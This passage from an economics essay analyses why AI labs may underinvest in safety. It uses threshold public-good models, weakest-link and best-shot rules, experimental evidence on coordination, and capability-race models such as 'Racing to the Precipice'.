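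The widest range is the most informative because a token there has a one-in-five chance of being decisive whatever the others do. A student who cared only about expected earnings would never spend it when the good is worth 3 and would always spend it when the good is worth 6. Students actually spent the token in half of the choices in the first case and 70 percent in the second. This noise helped the low-value groups, whose good had a 50 percent chance of being provided even though theory predicts that nobody would contribute.

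Students contributed more often when they had a higher chance of being decisive. McBride calculated this chance from their reported beliefs instead of asking about it directly. Students contributed slightly less than half the time when it was well below the cost-to-value ratio, $c/v$, and about three-quarters of the time when it was far above. Overall, 65 percent of choices matched the rule of contributing when the chance of being decisive exceeds $c/v$, so the rule describes a tendency but predicts individual choices poorly.

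Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) found a much sharper effect in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each group member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold always averaged 150 chips, so no group could reach it with the €0.10 chips alone.

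A student's last expensive chip has a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width $R$, the chip has a $1/R$ chance of saving the student €15. It is therefore worth buying, provided the others do their part, when

$$\frac{15}{R} \ge 0.95, \quad\text{or}\quad R \le 15.8 .$$

This is the density condition again, with $v = 15$ and $f = 1/R$. Zero contribution is an equilibrium at every width $R$, but full protection is one only when $R$ is below 15.8.

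| Threshold range | Result in ten groups | Students who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 groups avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 groups safe for certain, 6 with at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | none avoided catastrophe | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | none avoided catastrophe | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 1 group cut the risk by 7 percent | 18% |

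The large jump between a range of 10 and a range of 20 occurs where the theory predicts. Students who were predicted to spend nothing still spent something, largely on cheap chips. But cheap chips alone could bring a group only to 100, the level at which protection begins in the widest range.

The two experiments differ in what groups could achieve when they knew the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg's students in Magdeburg exchanged pledges before paying, and in the first row nearly all of them kept their pledges. McBride's students were strangers who couldn't talk, so they may have coordinated little even with a known threshold, leaving little coordination for uncertainty to disrupt. AI labs publish commitments and watch each other, which makes them more like Barrett and Dannenberg's students.

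*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* found that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when losses only grow gradually. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that earlier experiments on uncertain thresholds gave participants known probabilities. But no AI developer has a reliable probability distribution for how much safety work is enough. In related experiments on shared resources of unknown size, people who were less certain tended to overestimate the resource and take too much. A lab that made the same mistake would overestimate how much risk it can safely take.

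### Learning where the threshold lies

A lab would have a private reason to pay for research that could reveal the threshold. In *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026) compare a player who must take the same action for every possible threshold with one who can choose after learning it. Suppose an investment costs 2, safety is worth 8, and the investment has a 20 percent chance of being decisive. An uninformed lab does not invest because its expected gain would be $1.6 - 2 = -0.4$. An informed lab invests only when its investment would be decisive, so its expected gain is $0.2 \times 6 = 1.2$, which is the most it would pay for the information.

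Public information can raise the chance of safety much more. In the earlier example, three labs face a standard deviation of 4 and none of them invests. Suppose someone measures $T$ exactly and tells all three. There is a 16 percent chance that $T$ is 8 or less, in which case one lab would fund the whole amount if the others contributed nothing. Otherwise, $T$ almost certainly lies between 8 and 24, where success and zero contribution are both equilibria. The announcement therefore raises the chance of safety from 0.1 percent to at least 16 percent, and to almost 100 percent if the labs always coordinate on success.

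Partly reducing uncertainty about the threshold may achieve nothing. Narrowing the standard deviation from 4 to 3 leaves the labs' safety investment at zero, and narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 didn't save any of the groups in Magdeburg. Those groups needed to know the threshold to within about 5 percent of its average, though higher stakes would have widened that margin.

Information about the threshold can even be harmful. In the bottom right cell of McBride's example, a lone contributor has a 20 percent chance of reaching the threshold, which is enough to justify a cost of 15 percent of the value. All five players therefore contribute, regardless of what they expect the others to do. If they learn that the threshold is 4, no one can reach it alone, and zero contribution becomes an equilibrium again. But the information can also keep them from contributing more than the threshold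 requires.

Uncertainty about rivals' spending has much the same effect as uncertainty about the threshold, because a lab's chance of tipping the outcome depends on the gap between $T$ and what the others spend. Suppose a lab knows $T$ to within a standard deviation of 1 but its rivals' total only to within 4. If both errors are normal and independent, the gap has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 4^2} \approx 4.1$. Again, no unit of effort is worthwhile for the lab, even though it has a good estimate of the threshold.

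This may be why it can help to let people see whether others have researched the threshold. In *You Know, So I Know!*, Stangenberg and Xu (2025) gave each participant in a pair 10 units of money and set the pair a threshold that was equally likely to be 10 or 20. Each could contribute 0, 5 or 10, and success was worth 15 to each. Without further information, pairs succeeded 27 percent of the time. Success rose to 39 percent when participants could acquire a private signal about the threshold that was 90 percent accurate, and to 50 percent when each could also see whether the other had acquired a signal, but not the signal itself.

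In the last version, people contributed more if their partner had also acquired a signal and less if the partner had not. When both had acquired one, they succeeded 69 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent when neither could see what the other had done. A lab might similarly encourage its rivals by disclosing that it is running a serious study of some danger, even if it must keep the results confidential. But the experiment had only two players and two possible thresholds, which made coordination much easier than it would be in the AI industry.

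### If real safety has no threshold

An obvious objection to a fixed threshold is that safety comes in degrees. Nitzan and Romano had a similar worry. Their example, which Barbieri and Malueg quote, is a firm fighting a court case that will set a precedent for others. Spending more raises the firm's chance of winning, but no known sum guarantees victory. Nitzan and Romano modelled this by making the threshold uncertain. Barbieri and Malueg explain that this works because the probability that a total is sufficient can equally well be read as the amount of a continuous public good.

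The condition $v f(S) = c$ therefore holds in both cases, and the objection applies only when the threshold is known. The remaining dispute is over how steeply the chance of safety rises at developers' current level of effort.

In the smooth alternative, safety knowledge keeps lowering the hazard rate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures the stock of knowledge, $K$, in units such that adding $\ln 2$, about 0.69, halves the hazard. If the hazard without this knowledge would add up to $H_0$ over the dangerous period, and the knowledge is in place from the start, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is

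$$F(K) = \exp(-H_0 e^{-K}) .$$

In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent. Halving the hazard once would reduce it to 50 percent, and the next three halvings would reduce it to 29, 16 and then 8 percent. A developer that would lose \$10 billion in a catastrophe should be willing to pay up to \$2.5 billion for the first halving, even if no other developer does anything. An equilibrium in which nobody contributes would therefore require a much higher cost of contributing.

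Even this curve has a region where effort seems hopeless. Its slope is $f(K) = He^{-H}$, where $H = H_0 e^{-K}$ is the total remaining hazard, and it is steepest when $H = 1$, which corresponds to a 63 percent chance of catastrophe. If $H$ is 10, catastrophe is almost certain, and halving the hazard lowers its probability by only 0.7 points. More effort by one developer makes additional effort by the others more valuable while the risk is above 63 percent, and less valuable once it is below. A single threshold would produce the same curve if its location were uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 halvings of the hazard.

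A person's estimate of the risk affects which incentive problem they should expect. If catastrophe is nearly certain without a large joint effort, each lab may see no point in starting. If the risk is already around 10 percent, each lab's work has some value whatever the others do, but each is tempted to leave the work to the others.

Gan notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes, so the steepness of the real curve is unknown. In the scenario, a lab that puts all its computing power into safety research needs 2.9 months to halve the hazard, but that figure comes from forecasters' judgments. Timing also matters because knowledge gained early reduces every later hazard. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, moving computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from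 75 to 51 percent, about as much as halving the hazard from the start would.

### A small chance of a large effect

A lab that says its own effort will almost certainly make no difference is often right, but the effort may still be worthwhile. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each expensive chip in that range had only a 1 percent chance of tipping the outcome. Tipping it would save ten people €15 each, so a chip that cost €1 was worth €2 to the group: €1.50 in expected losses avoided, plus the €0.50 that every chip paid out. The group should therefore have bought all 200 chips, even though only one of the last 100 would have tipped the outcome.

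The buyer's own share of that benefit was €0.20, so a student who understood the expected-value argument but counted only her own money would still have refused to pay €1. Large stakes justify acting on a small chance only for someone who also counts the benefits to others.

The gap is wider for AI companies. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world \$100 trillion and one company \$500 billion, and a safety project costs \$50 million. The company should fund the project if it has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being decisive, while a 1 in 2 million chance would be enough to justify the project for the world. At 1 in 100,000, the project is worth \$1 billion to the world but only \$5 million to the company, so the company would decline it. Most of the company's \$500 billion loss is presumably its own market value, and shareholders can't lose more than that however bad the catastrophe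 is.

Even a lab that counts everyone's losses may not find its first unit of spending worthwhile. Consider a lab that cares as much about the other two as about itself, again with a standard deviation of 4. If nobody has spent anything, its first unit raises the chance of safety by less than 0.2 points, which is worth 0.04 to the three labs together and costs 1. A unit is worth its cost only after the total has reached 6.7. The full programme of 17.3 units is worth 21.7, but a lab that judged each unit separately would never begin it.

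## When the least careful or the most successful developer sets the outcome

In the examples so far, a unit of effort by one lab has been worth as much as a unit by another, but safety doesn't always work this way. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian illustrates three cases with a city's defences. In the first, the strength of the wall depends on the total work of all the builders. In the second, an attacker can climb over the lowest stretch of the wall, so only the height of that stretch matters. In the third, the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

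Write $E$ for the effort that counts towards safety. The three rules are

$$E = s_1 + \dots + s_n, \qquad E = \min(s_1, \dots, s_n), \qquad E = \max(s_1, \dots, s_n).$$

Economists call the minimum the weakest-link rule and the maximum the best-shot rule. The sum fits labs that pool their research, where each finding adds to a shared stock. The minimum fits a danger that any one lab could cause by releasing a badly protected model. The maximum fits the search for an alignment technique that every lab can use once someone finds it.

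To compare the rules, suppose three labs each value safety at 10 and pay 1 per unit of effort. Catastrophe is certain if $E$ is zero, and each unit of $E$ halves the remaining risk. The first unit is worth 5 to a lab, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and the fourth about 0.63. A lab acting alone would buy three units.

| Rule | What the labs do in equilibrium | Chance of safety | What they would choose jointly | Chance of safety |
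|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 units in total | 87.5% | 4 units in total | 94% |
| Minimum | the same amount each, from 0 to 3 | 0 to 87.5% | 3 units each | 87.5% |
| Maximum | one lab spends 3, the others 0 | 87.5% | one lab spends 4 | 94% |

### One careless lab

Suppose the weakest-link rule applies and all three labs spend 2. A lab that cuts its spending to 1 saves 1 but loses protection worth 2.5 to it, because $E$ also falls to 1. A lab that raises its spending to 3 pays 1 more and gains nothing, because the other two keep $E$ at 2. No lab therefore has a reason to change its spending, and the same is true if they all spend 0, 1 or 3. If they all spend 4, a lab does have a reason to cut back, because it can save 1 by giving up protection worth only 0.63 to it.

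With the sum, labs stop where $v f(S) = c$. Here a common level $m$ is an equilibrium whenever

$$v f(x) \ge c \quad \text{for every } x \text{ up to } m,$$

assuming, as in the example, that each further unit adds less safety than the one before. The equality has become an inequality because a lab can lower $E$ by itself but can't raise it. Each lab is decisive in only one direction.

If one lab spends nothing on safety, the other two gain nothing by spending, so they have no reason to do so. If total spending set the outcome instead, they would make up the missing units themselves. Even the suspicion that a rival will be careless may be enough to stop a lab from spending. If its rivals decide independently, a lab choosing between 3 units and none must be 59 percent confident that each of two rivals will spend 3. With nine rivals, it must be 89 percent confident in each.

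A lab can also be careless because it has less to lose. If one of the three values safety at only 3, it will invest in only one unit, since a second is worth just 0.75 to it. The others then stop at one unit too, and the chance of safety falls to 50 percent. In Varian's terms, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the reliability of the whole system. He also shows that if costs differ at random, adding more parties makes the system more reliable under the sum rule but less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because a larger group is likely to contain both a more eager member and a more reluctant one.

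### Why Hirshleifer was optimistic

The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced this comparison in 1983 and argued that the weakest-link rule makes underprovision much less severe. When contributions are summed, a lab that buys one more unit pays the whole cost, while two thirds of the benefit goes to the other labs. A lab can't free ride in this way under the weakest-link rule, because another lab's extra effort achieves nothing on its own. Raising $E$ by one unit takes a unit from every lab, so the group's cost and benefit are both three times those of a single lab. The labs would therefore jointly choose 3 units each, which is also their best equilibrium.

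This claim is about the gap between what labs do and what they would choose jointly. In the table, the chance of safety is no higher under the weakest-link rule than under the sum, even though the labs spend three times as much. The gap closes because safety becomes so expensive that the labs would jointly choose less of it.

The argument also requires the labs to reach their best equilibrium. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to the original paper, again puts the outcome at the top of the range. One justification is that labs may act in turn. A lab that moves first and spends 3 knows that the others will do best by matching it. Varian shows that only the best equilibrium remains when each party can see what the previous one did.

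It also matters that the labs are alike. When the group includes the lab that values safety at 3, it would do best if every lab invested 2 units, but that lab stops at 1. Going to 2 would raise each careful lab's payoff by 1.5 and lower the third lab's by 0.25, so the careful labs would have to compensate it. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, find that when costs are privately known, even the best weakest-link equilibrium is inefficient.

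The assumption that matters most for AI is that nobody gains from getting ahead. Hirshleifer used his theory to explain why people are so often unselfish in a disaster, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. People filling sandbags aren't usually competing for a prize. Varian's payoff also includes only the value of safety and the cost of effort. The result changes if a lab can move staff from safety to work that improves its chance of beating its rivals. When all three labs spend 3, a lab that drops to 2 loses protection worth 1.25 and saves 1, so it benefits from the cut if the competitive gain is more than 0.25. Dropping from 2 to 1 requires a gain of more than 1.5, so as the gain grows, the best equilibrium disappears first. Polborn's model, in which one sufficiently reckless developer dooms everyone, combines the weakest-link rule with a prize for getting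 ahead.

### Waiting for somebody else's breakthrough

The best-shot rule has the opposite problem. If one lab has spent 3 on a technique that everybody can use, another lab would have to spend 4 to gain another 0.63. If two labs spend different amounts, the smaller effort contributes nothing, and if they spend the same, either could stop without making anyone less safe. So at most one lab invests in equilibrium. The lab that spends 3 ends up with 5.75, while the labs that spend nothing get 8.75.

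Each lab would therefore rather wait while another does the work, as in the volunteer's dilemma. If the labs decide in turn and can see each other's decisions, the first two spend nothing and the last pays for everything. A lab gains from committing early and publicly to do no work on the problem. Varian shows that deciding in turn can also leave the work to a party that cares less about it. If two labs decide at the same time, the one that values safety more does the work. If that lab decides first and values safety only slightly more than its rival, it can leave the rival to pay, and the rival buys less safety than the first lab would have. If it values safety much more than its rival, it may prefer to do the work itself.

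Spending a given sum on research rarely guarantees a technique. Suppose that an attempt costs 3 and succeeds half the time, independently of other attempts. The first attempt is worth 5 to a lab, so one lab should make it. A second raises the chance of success from 50 to 75 percent, which is worth 7.5 to the group but only 2.5 to the lab that pays, so no second lab tries. A third attempt would still be worth 3.75 to the group, so the group would do best if all three labs tried.

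### Experiments with weakest links

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had participants contribute in sequence. As the theory predicts, participants free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. Contributing in sequence should lead players to the best weakest-link equilibrium, so this was a favourable test of that rule.

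Large groups that choose simultaneously do far worse. The best-known evidence comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose a whole number from 1 to 7, and a player who chose $s_i$ earned, in dollars,

$$0.60 + 0.20 \times \min(s_1, \dots, s_n) - 0.10 \times s_i .$$

Each player earned \$1.30 if everyone chose 7 and \$0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned \$0.10.

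Seven groups played ten rounds each. According to the summary in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2011), no group ever had a minimum above 4, and the minimum never stayed above 1 for more than three rounds. In two groups it was 1 in every round. No player could gain from another's failure, so rivalry can't explain the collapse.

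Pairs did much better. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) reports that two people who kept the same partner coordinated on 7, though pairs who changed partners every round did not. The cost of effort also mattered. When van Huyck and colleagues made it free to exceed the minimum, groups quickly rose to the highest level, but they fell back once effort cost money again. A developer's good track record from a time when safety was cheap may therefore be weak evidence of what it will do when safety becomes expensive.

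Devetag and Ortmann nevertheless conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, in and outside the laboratory. Later experimenters found many ways to prevent it, including smaller steps, more rounds and messages before play. Blume and Ortmann, for example, let groups of nine announce their intended numbers before choosing. Devetag and Ortmann cite this experiment as showing that messages can bring players quickly to the best outcome, but Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit stress that only one of its eight groups chose 7 unanimously in every round. Both descriptions can be true, but coordinating most of the time isn't enough when one lapse is fatal.

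Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit also describe work by Weber, who started with pairs, added people slowly, and ended up with large groups that coordinated well. Devetag and Ortmann add that this works only if newcomers know the group's history. These findings are encouraging for an industry with a handful of leading developers who meet repeatedly, as long as new ones don't arrive too fast.

### Ten people and an uncertain threshold

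None of these games had an uncertain threshold. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, compared the two rules in groups of ten students in Vienna, with a design close to that of Barrett and Dannenberg. Each student had 20 tokens. Contributing cost €0.10 for each of the first ten and €0.50 for each of the rest, and each token contributed paid €0.05 to every member of the group. Everyone lost €15 if the group failed. The ten contributions together had to reach the threshold under summation, while each student had to contribute at least a tenth of that amount under the weakest-link rule.

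When the threshold is uncertain, the weakest-link rule can in theory sustain equal contributions above zero, while summation cannot. Each of the more expensive tokens has a net cost of €0.45. Suppose the individual threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 10 to 20, and all ten students contribute the same number of tokens within that range. A student who holds back one token saves €0.45 but adds a 1 in 11 chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €1.36. Every equal contribution from 10 to 20 tokens is therefore an equilibrium. Under summation with a threshold range of 100 to 200, the same token has only a 1 in 101 chance of being decisive, which gives it an expected value of €0.15. This is less than its cost, and the only equilibrium in which all students contribute equally is zero.

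The students first made a choice without communicating and received no feedback. In new groups, they then exchanged non-binding pledges and proposals before choosing again. These are the results of the second round:

| Rule | Threshold | Most common contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 15 each | 15 | 90% |
| Weakest link | 14 to 16 each | 16 | 46% |
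| Weakest link | 10 to 20 each | 15 | 15% |
| Summation | 150 in total | 15 | 60% |
| Summation | 140 to 160 in total | 16 | 74% |
| Summation | 100 to 200 in total | 20 | 50% |

Under each rule, average contributions hardly differed between known and uncertain thresholds. The weakest-link groups failed because of a few individuals. With the widest range, 5 percent of students contributed nothing. A random group of ten has about a 40 percent chance of including at least one such student, and 4 of the 10 groups were certain to fail. Under summation, more students gave less than 15, but a quarter gave all 20, which partly made up for the shortfall.

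Pledges helped most under the weakest-link rule, where everybody had to contribute. When the threshold was known, they raised the chance of success from 30 to 90 percent under that rule and from 30 to 60 percent under summation. When the range of possible thresholds was widest, weakest-link groups without pledges had only a 2 percent chance of success.

The summation results contradict those from Magdeburg, where uncertainty ruined cooperation. Carlsson and colleagues point out that their students largely kept their pledges, while Barrett and Dannenberg's gave about half of what they had promised, perhaps because they had learned in practice rounds to expect broken promises. Tokens also cost more in Magdeburg. In the range from 140 to 160, a token's chance of being decisive was worth €0.71, which is more than its net cost of €0.45 in Vienna but less than the €0.95 it cost in Magdeburg. This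 difference can't explain the result for the widest range, where contributing didn't pay in either experiment.

### Which rule fits AI

Blomquist and colleagues, who treat AI safety as a global public good, use all three rules. They suggest pooled effort for developing shared safety-assessment standards. They apply the weakest-link rule to basic safety and monitoring, which would have to exist wherever anyone develops or deploys AI. Their candidates for a best shot include advances in formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. They don't settle on a mix, and they note that the sixteen of them don't necessarily agree with every point.

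International statements on AI differ even on what the public good is. One, from a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice, emphasises safety protocols and ways to verify them, while another, the Manhattan Declaration, emphasises scientific understanding of AI. The choice affects whose contribution is decisive, because one lab's discovery can inform everybody, but a protocol against dangerous releases works only if every lab follows it.

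Blomquist and colleagues also doubt that successful developers would share their results. Some safety research makes systems more capable, so companies and states have reasons to keep it to themselves. Companies that expect to have to give their results away may also do less of this research. Calling safety everybody's responsibility could also let the leading developers off too lightly.

The strict weakest-link rule is most plausible when an adversary chooses the target. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use the least protected model that is good enough, and better protection at the other labs won't stop them. The rule fits accidents less well. If each lab has an independent chance of avoiding an accident, the chance that they all do is the product of those chances, as in Jensen and colleagues' race model. A careful lab's extra effort then still has some value when a rival is careless.

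Hirshleifer allows for such intermediate cases by ranking efforts from smallest to largest and giving each a weight:

$$E = w_1 s_{(1)} + w_2 s_{(2)} + \dots + w_n s_{(n)} .$$

Equal weights of 1 give the sum, and a weight of 1 on the smallest effort alone gives the minimum. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, from the smallest effort to the largest, $E$ is 2.25 if two labs each spend 3 and a third spends nothing, compared with 6 under the sum and 0 under the minimum. Nobody has measured these weights for AI.

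The rules can also apply to the same danger at different stages. One lab may discover a technique, but each lab then has to use it. If a rival's free technique halves the cost of effort, the earlier lab that values safety at 3 and stops at one unit will add a second, the others can match it, and the chance of safety rises from 50 to 75 percent. A lab with a careless rival may therefore do more for its own safety by making precautions cheaper for that rival than by adding to its own.

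## Close capability races and the price of safety

In the threshold games so far, a unit of safety effort has used the same amount of a lab's resources whatever its rivals were doing. In a race, safety effort also reduces the lab's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on how close its rivals are.

Suppose two labs compete for a prize $P$, and the more capable one wins unless luck intervenes. Let $g$ be a lab's lead over its rival, which is negative if the lab is behind. The lab wins if $g$ plus a random amount is above zero. If good and bad luck are equally likely and $h$ is the probability density of the random amount, one more unit of capability is worth

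$$P \times h(g) .$$

An extra unit of capability is worth the prize times the chance that luck leaves the labs so close that the unit decides who wins. With a prize of 100 and normally distributed luck with a standard deviation of 10, the unit is worth about 4.0 at a tie, 2.4 at a gap of 10 and 0.5 at a gap of 20. These values are the same for the leader and the laggard because the bell curve is symmetric.

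If a unit of safety costs a unit of capability, the same figures are the price of safety. A lab should then buy one more unit if

$$v \times \Pr(\text{the unit is decisive}) \;\ge\; c + P \times h(g) .$$

Suppose the unit has a 1 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe that would cost the lab 200, and its cost in money is negligible. The unit is worth 2 to the lab, which buys it if the gap is more than about 12 in either direction. If the rival is closer than that, the lab puts the resources into capability instead. (As before, the sum ignores that a catastrophe would spoil the prize.)

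Luck changes the price in a way that is easy to get wrong:

| Standard deviation of luck | Price at a tie | Gap of 10 | Gap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

When luck plays a larger role in the race, investing in safety reduces a lab's expected winnings less if the rivals are level, but more if they are far apart. Added up over all possible gaps in capability, these reductions always equal the whole prize, so more luck only spreads them over a wider range of gaps.

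Adding safety lowers a lab's chance of winning only if the lab acts alone. If both labs add a unit of safety, the gap between them stays the same, and so do their chances of winning. Evenly matched labs that can monitor each other may therefore be able to increase safety together.

### Three kinds of contest

The formula comes from Lazear and Rosen (1981), who studied firms that pay workers by rank in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. Tullock (1980), in *Efficient Rent Seeking*, used a different rule, in which the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. With capabilities $k_i$ and $k_j$, lab $i$ wins with probability

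$$\frac{k_i^{\,r}}{k_i^{\,r} + k_j^{\,r}} .$$

The exponent $r$ is the contest sensitivity, which measures how strongly a small advantage raises the chance of winning. If $r$ is 1, each lab's chance equals its share of total capability. In the third kind of contest, the more capable lab always wins. The other two kinds approach this case as luck disappears or $r$ grows.

The table gives the price of a unit of safety when the prize is 100 and the rival's capability is 100.

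| Contest | Level | Ahead by 10 | Ahead by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy ranking, standard deviation 10 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Tullock, $r = 1$ | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Tullock, $r = 16$ | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Winner takes all | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Under winner-takes-all rules, a lab tied with its rival loses its half share of the prize if it gives up any capability, while a lab that leads by 10 units can give up nearly 10 without losing any of the prize. In the simplest Tullock contest, the gap between the labs barely affects how much of the prize a lab loses by giving up capability. Under Tullock's rule, a fixed lead also matters less as both labs grow more capable. With $r = 16$, a tied lab loses prize share at a rate of 4.0 percentage points per unit of capability given up when both labs are at 100, and 2.0 points when both are at 200.

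Which type of contest fits AI depends on what developers can win. A small lead brings a small advantage if customers divide their spending among several good models, but it might win the whole prize if the first lab to automate AI research could pull away from everyone else.

### Leaders and laggards

Most races have many steps, and a lab can respond to whether it is ahead or behind. Harris and Vickers (1987) found in *Racing with Uncertainty* that the leader in such a race tries harder than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap narrows.

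The next step matters more when a race is close. Suppose two labs are racing to three successes and are equally likely to win each step. Winning the next step rather than losing it raises a lab's chance of winning the race by 100 percentage points when the score is 2–2, by 50 points at 2–1 and by 25 points at 2–0.

The cost of effort then gives the leader more incentive than the follower to win the next step. Suppose the prize is 100 and the final step at 2–2 costs each lab 20, so that reaching 2–2 is worth 30 to each. At 2–1, winning the next step is worth 70 to the leader, which gets 100 instead of 30, but only 30 to the follower, which gets 30 instead of nothing. Economists call the follower's loss of incentive "discouragement."

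If safety uses resources that could have won the next step, the leader in this example loses more than twice as much by investing in it as the follower does. A lab that falls far behind should therefore have less reason to cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise note that a competitor that learns it is far behind may give up the prize, which lowers the risk.

### A race decided by capability minus safety

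*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a winner-takes-all race between $n$ teams in which taking more safety precautions lowers a team's chance of winning.

1. Each team gets a capability $x$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $\mu$.
2. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest $x - s$ builds the first powerful AI.
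4. That AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works. The number $e$ is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing just under $s - \Delta$. The runner-up would then expect $s - \Delta$, compared with $(1-e)s$ if it let the leader win. These are equal when

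$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e} ,$$

so this is the most safety the leader can afford, up to the maximum of 1. With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance of disaster. With enmity of 0.5, the same lead means 40 percent. At an exact tie, the winner takes no precautions at all, however mild the enmity. The leader wins in every case, and it gives up safety only to keep the runner-up from overtaking.

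If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose the same $s$. A team that cuts its safety by a small $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more than losing. But it also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk in the one case in $n$ where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at $s = \mu/(en)$.

In between, a team may know its own capability but not its rivals'. It then chooses $s = x/(en - e + 1)$, so stronger teams are more careful. Here is the chance of disaster in each case when $\mu = 2$:

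| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, partly because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams then take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With $\mu = 5$ and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

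Surprisingly, knowing more makes the outcome worse. Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-knowledge case resembled the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

The model's bleakest prediction, that tied rivals take no precautions, holds only if luck plays no part in the race. High enmity is also implausible for a company whose owners and staff would suffer in the disaster, since $e = 1$ means they are indifferent between the disaster and losing the race. Lower enmity leads to more precautions only if the teams differ in capability.

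### When it helps to know a rival's position

Uncertainty about a rival has the same effect as extra luck. In the first example of this section, suppose a lab's estimate of the gap also has an error with a standard deviation of 10. The two sources of noise then have a combined standard deviation of about 14. For a lab that believes it is level, the price of safety falls from 4.0 to 2.8, so secrecy makes it more careful. For a lab that believes it is 20 ahead, the price rises from 0.5 to 1.0, so secrecy makes it less careful.

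Emery-Xu and colleagues worked out which effect is larger by adding luck to Armstrong and colleagues' race. They have two rivals, and rival $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-m(k_i - k_j)}} ,$$

where $k$ is capability minus safety, $e$ is here the base of natural logarithms, and $m$ is the contest sensitivity. At a tie, a unit of capability is worth $m/4$ of the prize. As $m$ grows without limit, the race turns into the winner-takes-all version.

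In their main example, with $\mu = 1.44$ and enmity of 0.9, the race is safer when the rivals know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, provided that $m$ is below about 6. Above that, the knowledge makes the race more dangerous. At $m = 6$, a rival with a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time, and one with a lead of 1 wins 99.8 percent of the time. So the knowledge increases the danger only when luck plays a small part, and the increase may be slight. With the same $\mu$ and enmity but no luck at all, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 percent whether or not the rivals know each other's capabilities.

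The switch happens because rivals who know they are equally capable respond strongly to luck. The less they improve their odds by giving up a little safety, the more safety they keep. Rivals who can't see each other's capabilities respond more slowly, because a weak one still suspects that it is behind and needs to take risks.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. They let the winner's safety count for a share $\gamma$ of the total and the loser's for the rest. When nobody knows any capability, equilibrium safety is then proportional to

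$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)(1-\text{enmity}),$$

as long as it stays below the maximum. With enmity of 0.9, moving from $\gamma = 1$ to equal shares cuts safety by 45 percent. Part of the benefit of a rival's precautions now goes to the other side if the other side wins, which adds the usual public-good problem to the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate contest sensitivity with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments expected that more effort would bring success. Spending on the bomb rose steeply, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that safety got a smaller share. The history fits the model, but by 1942 the United States had also entered the war, which would have produced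 much the same change.

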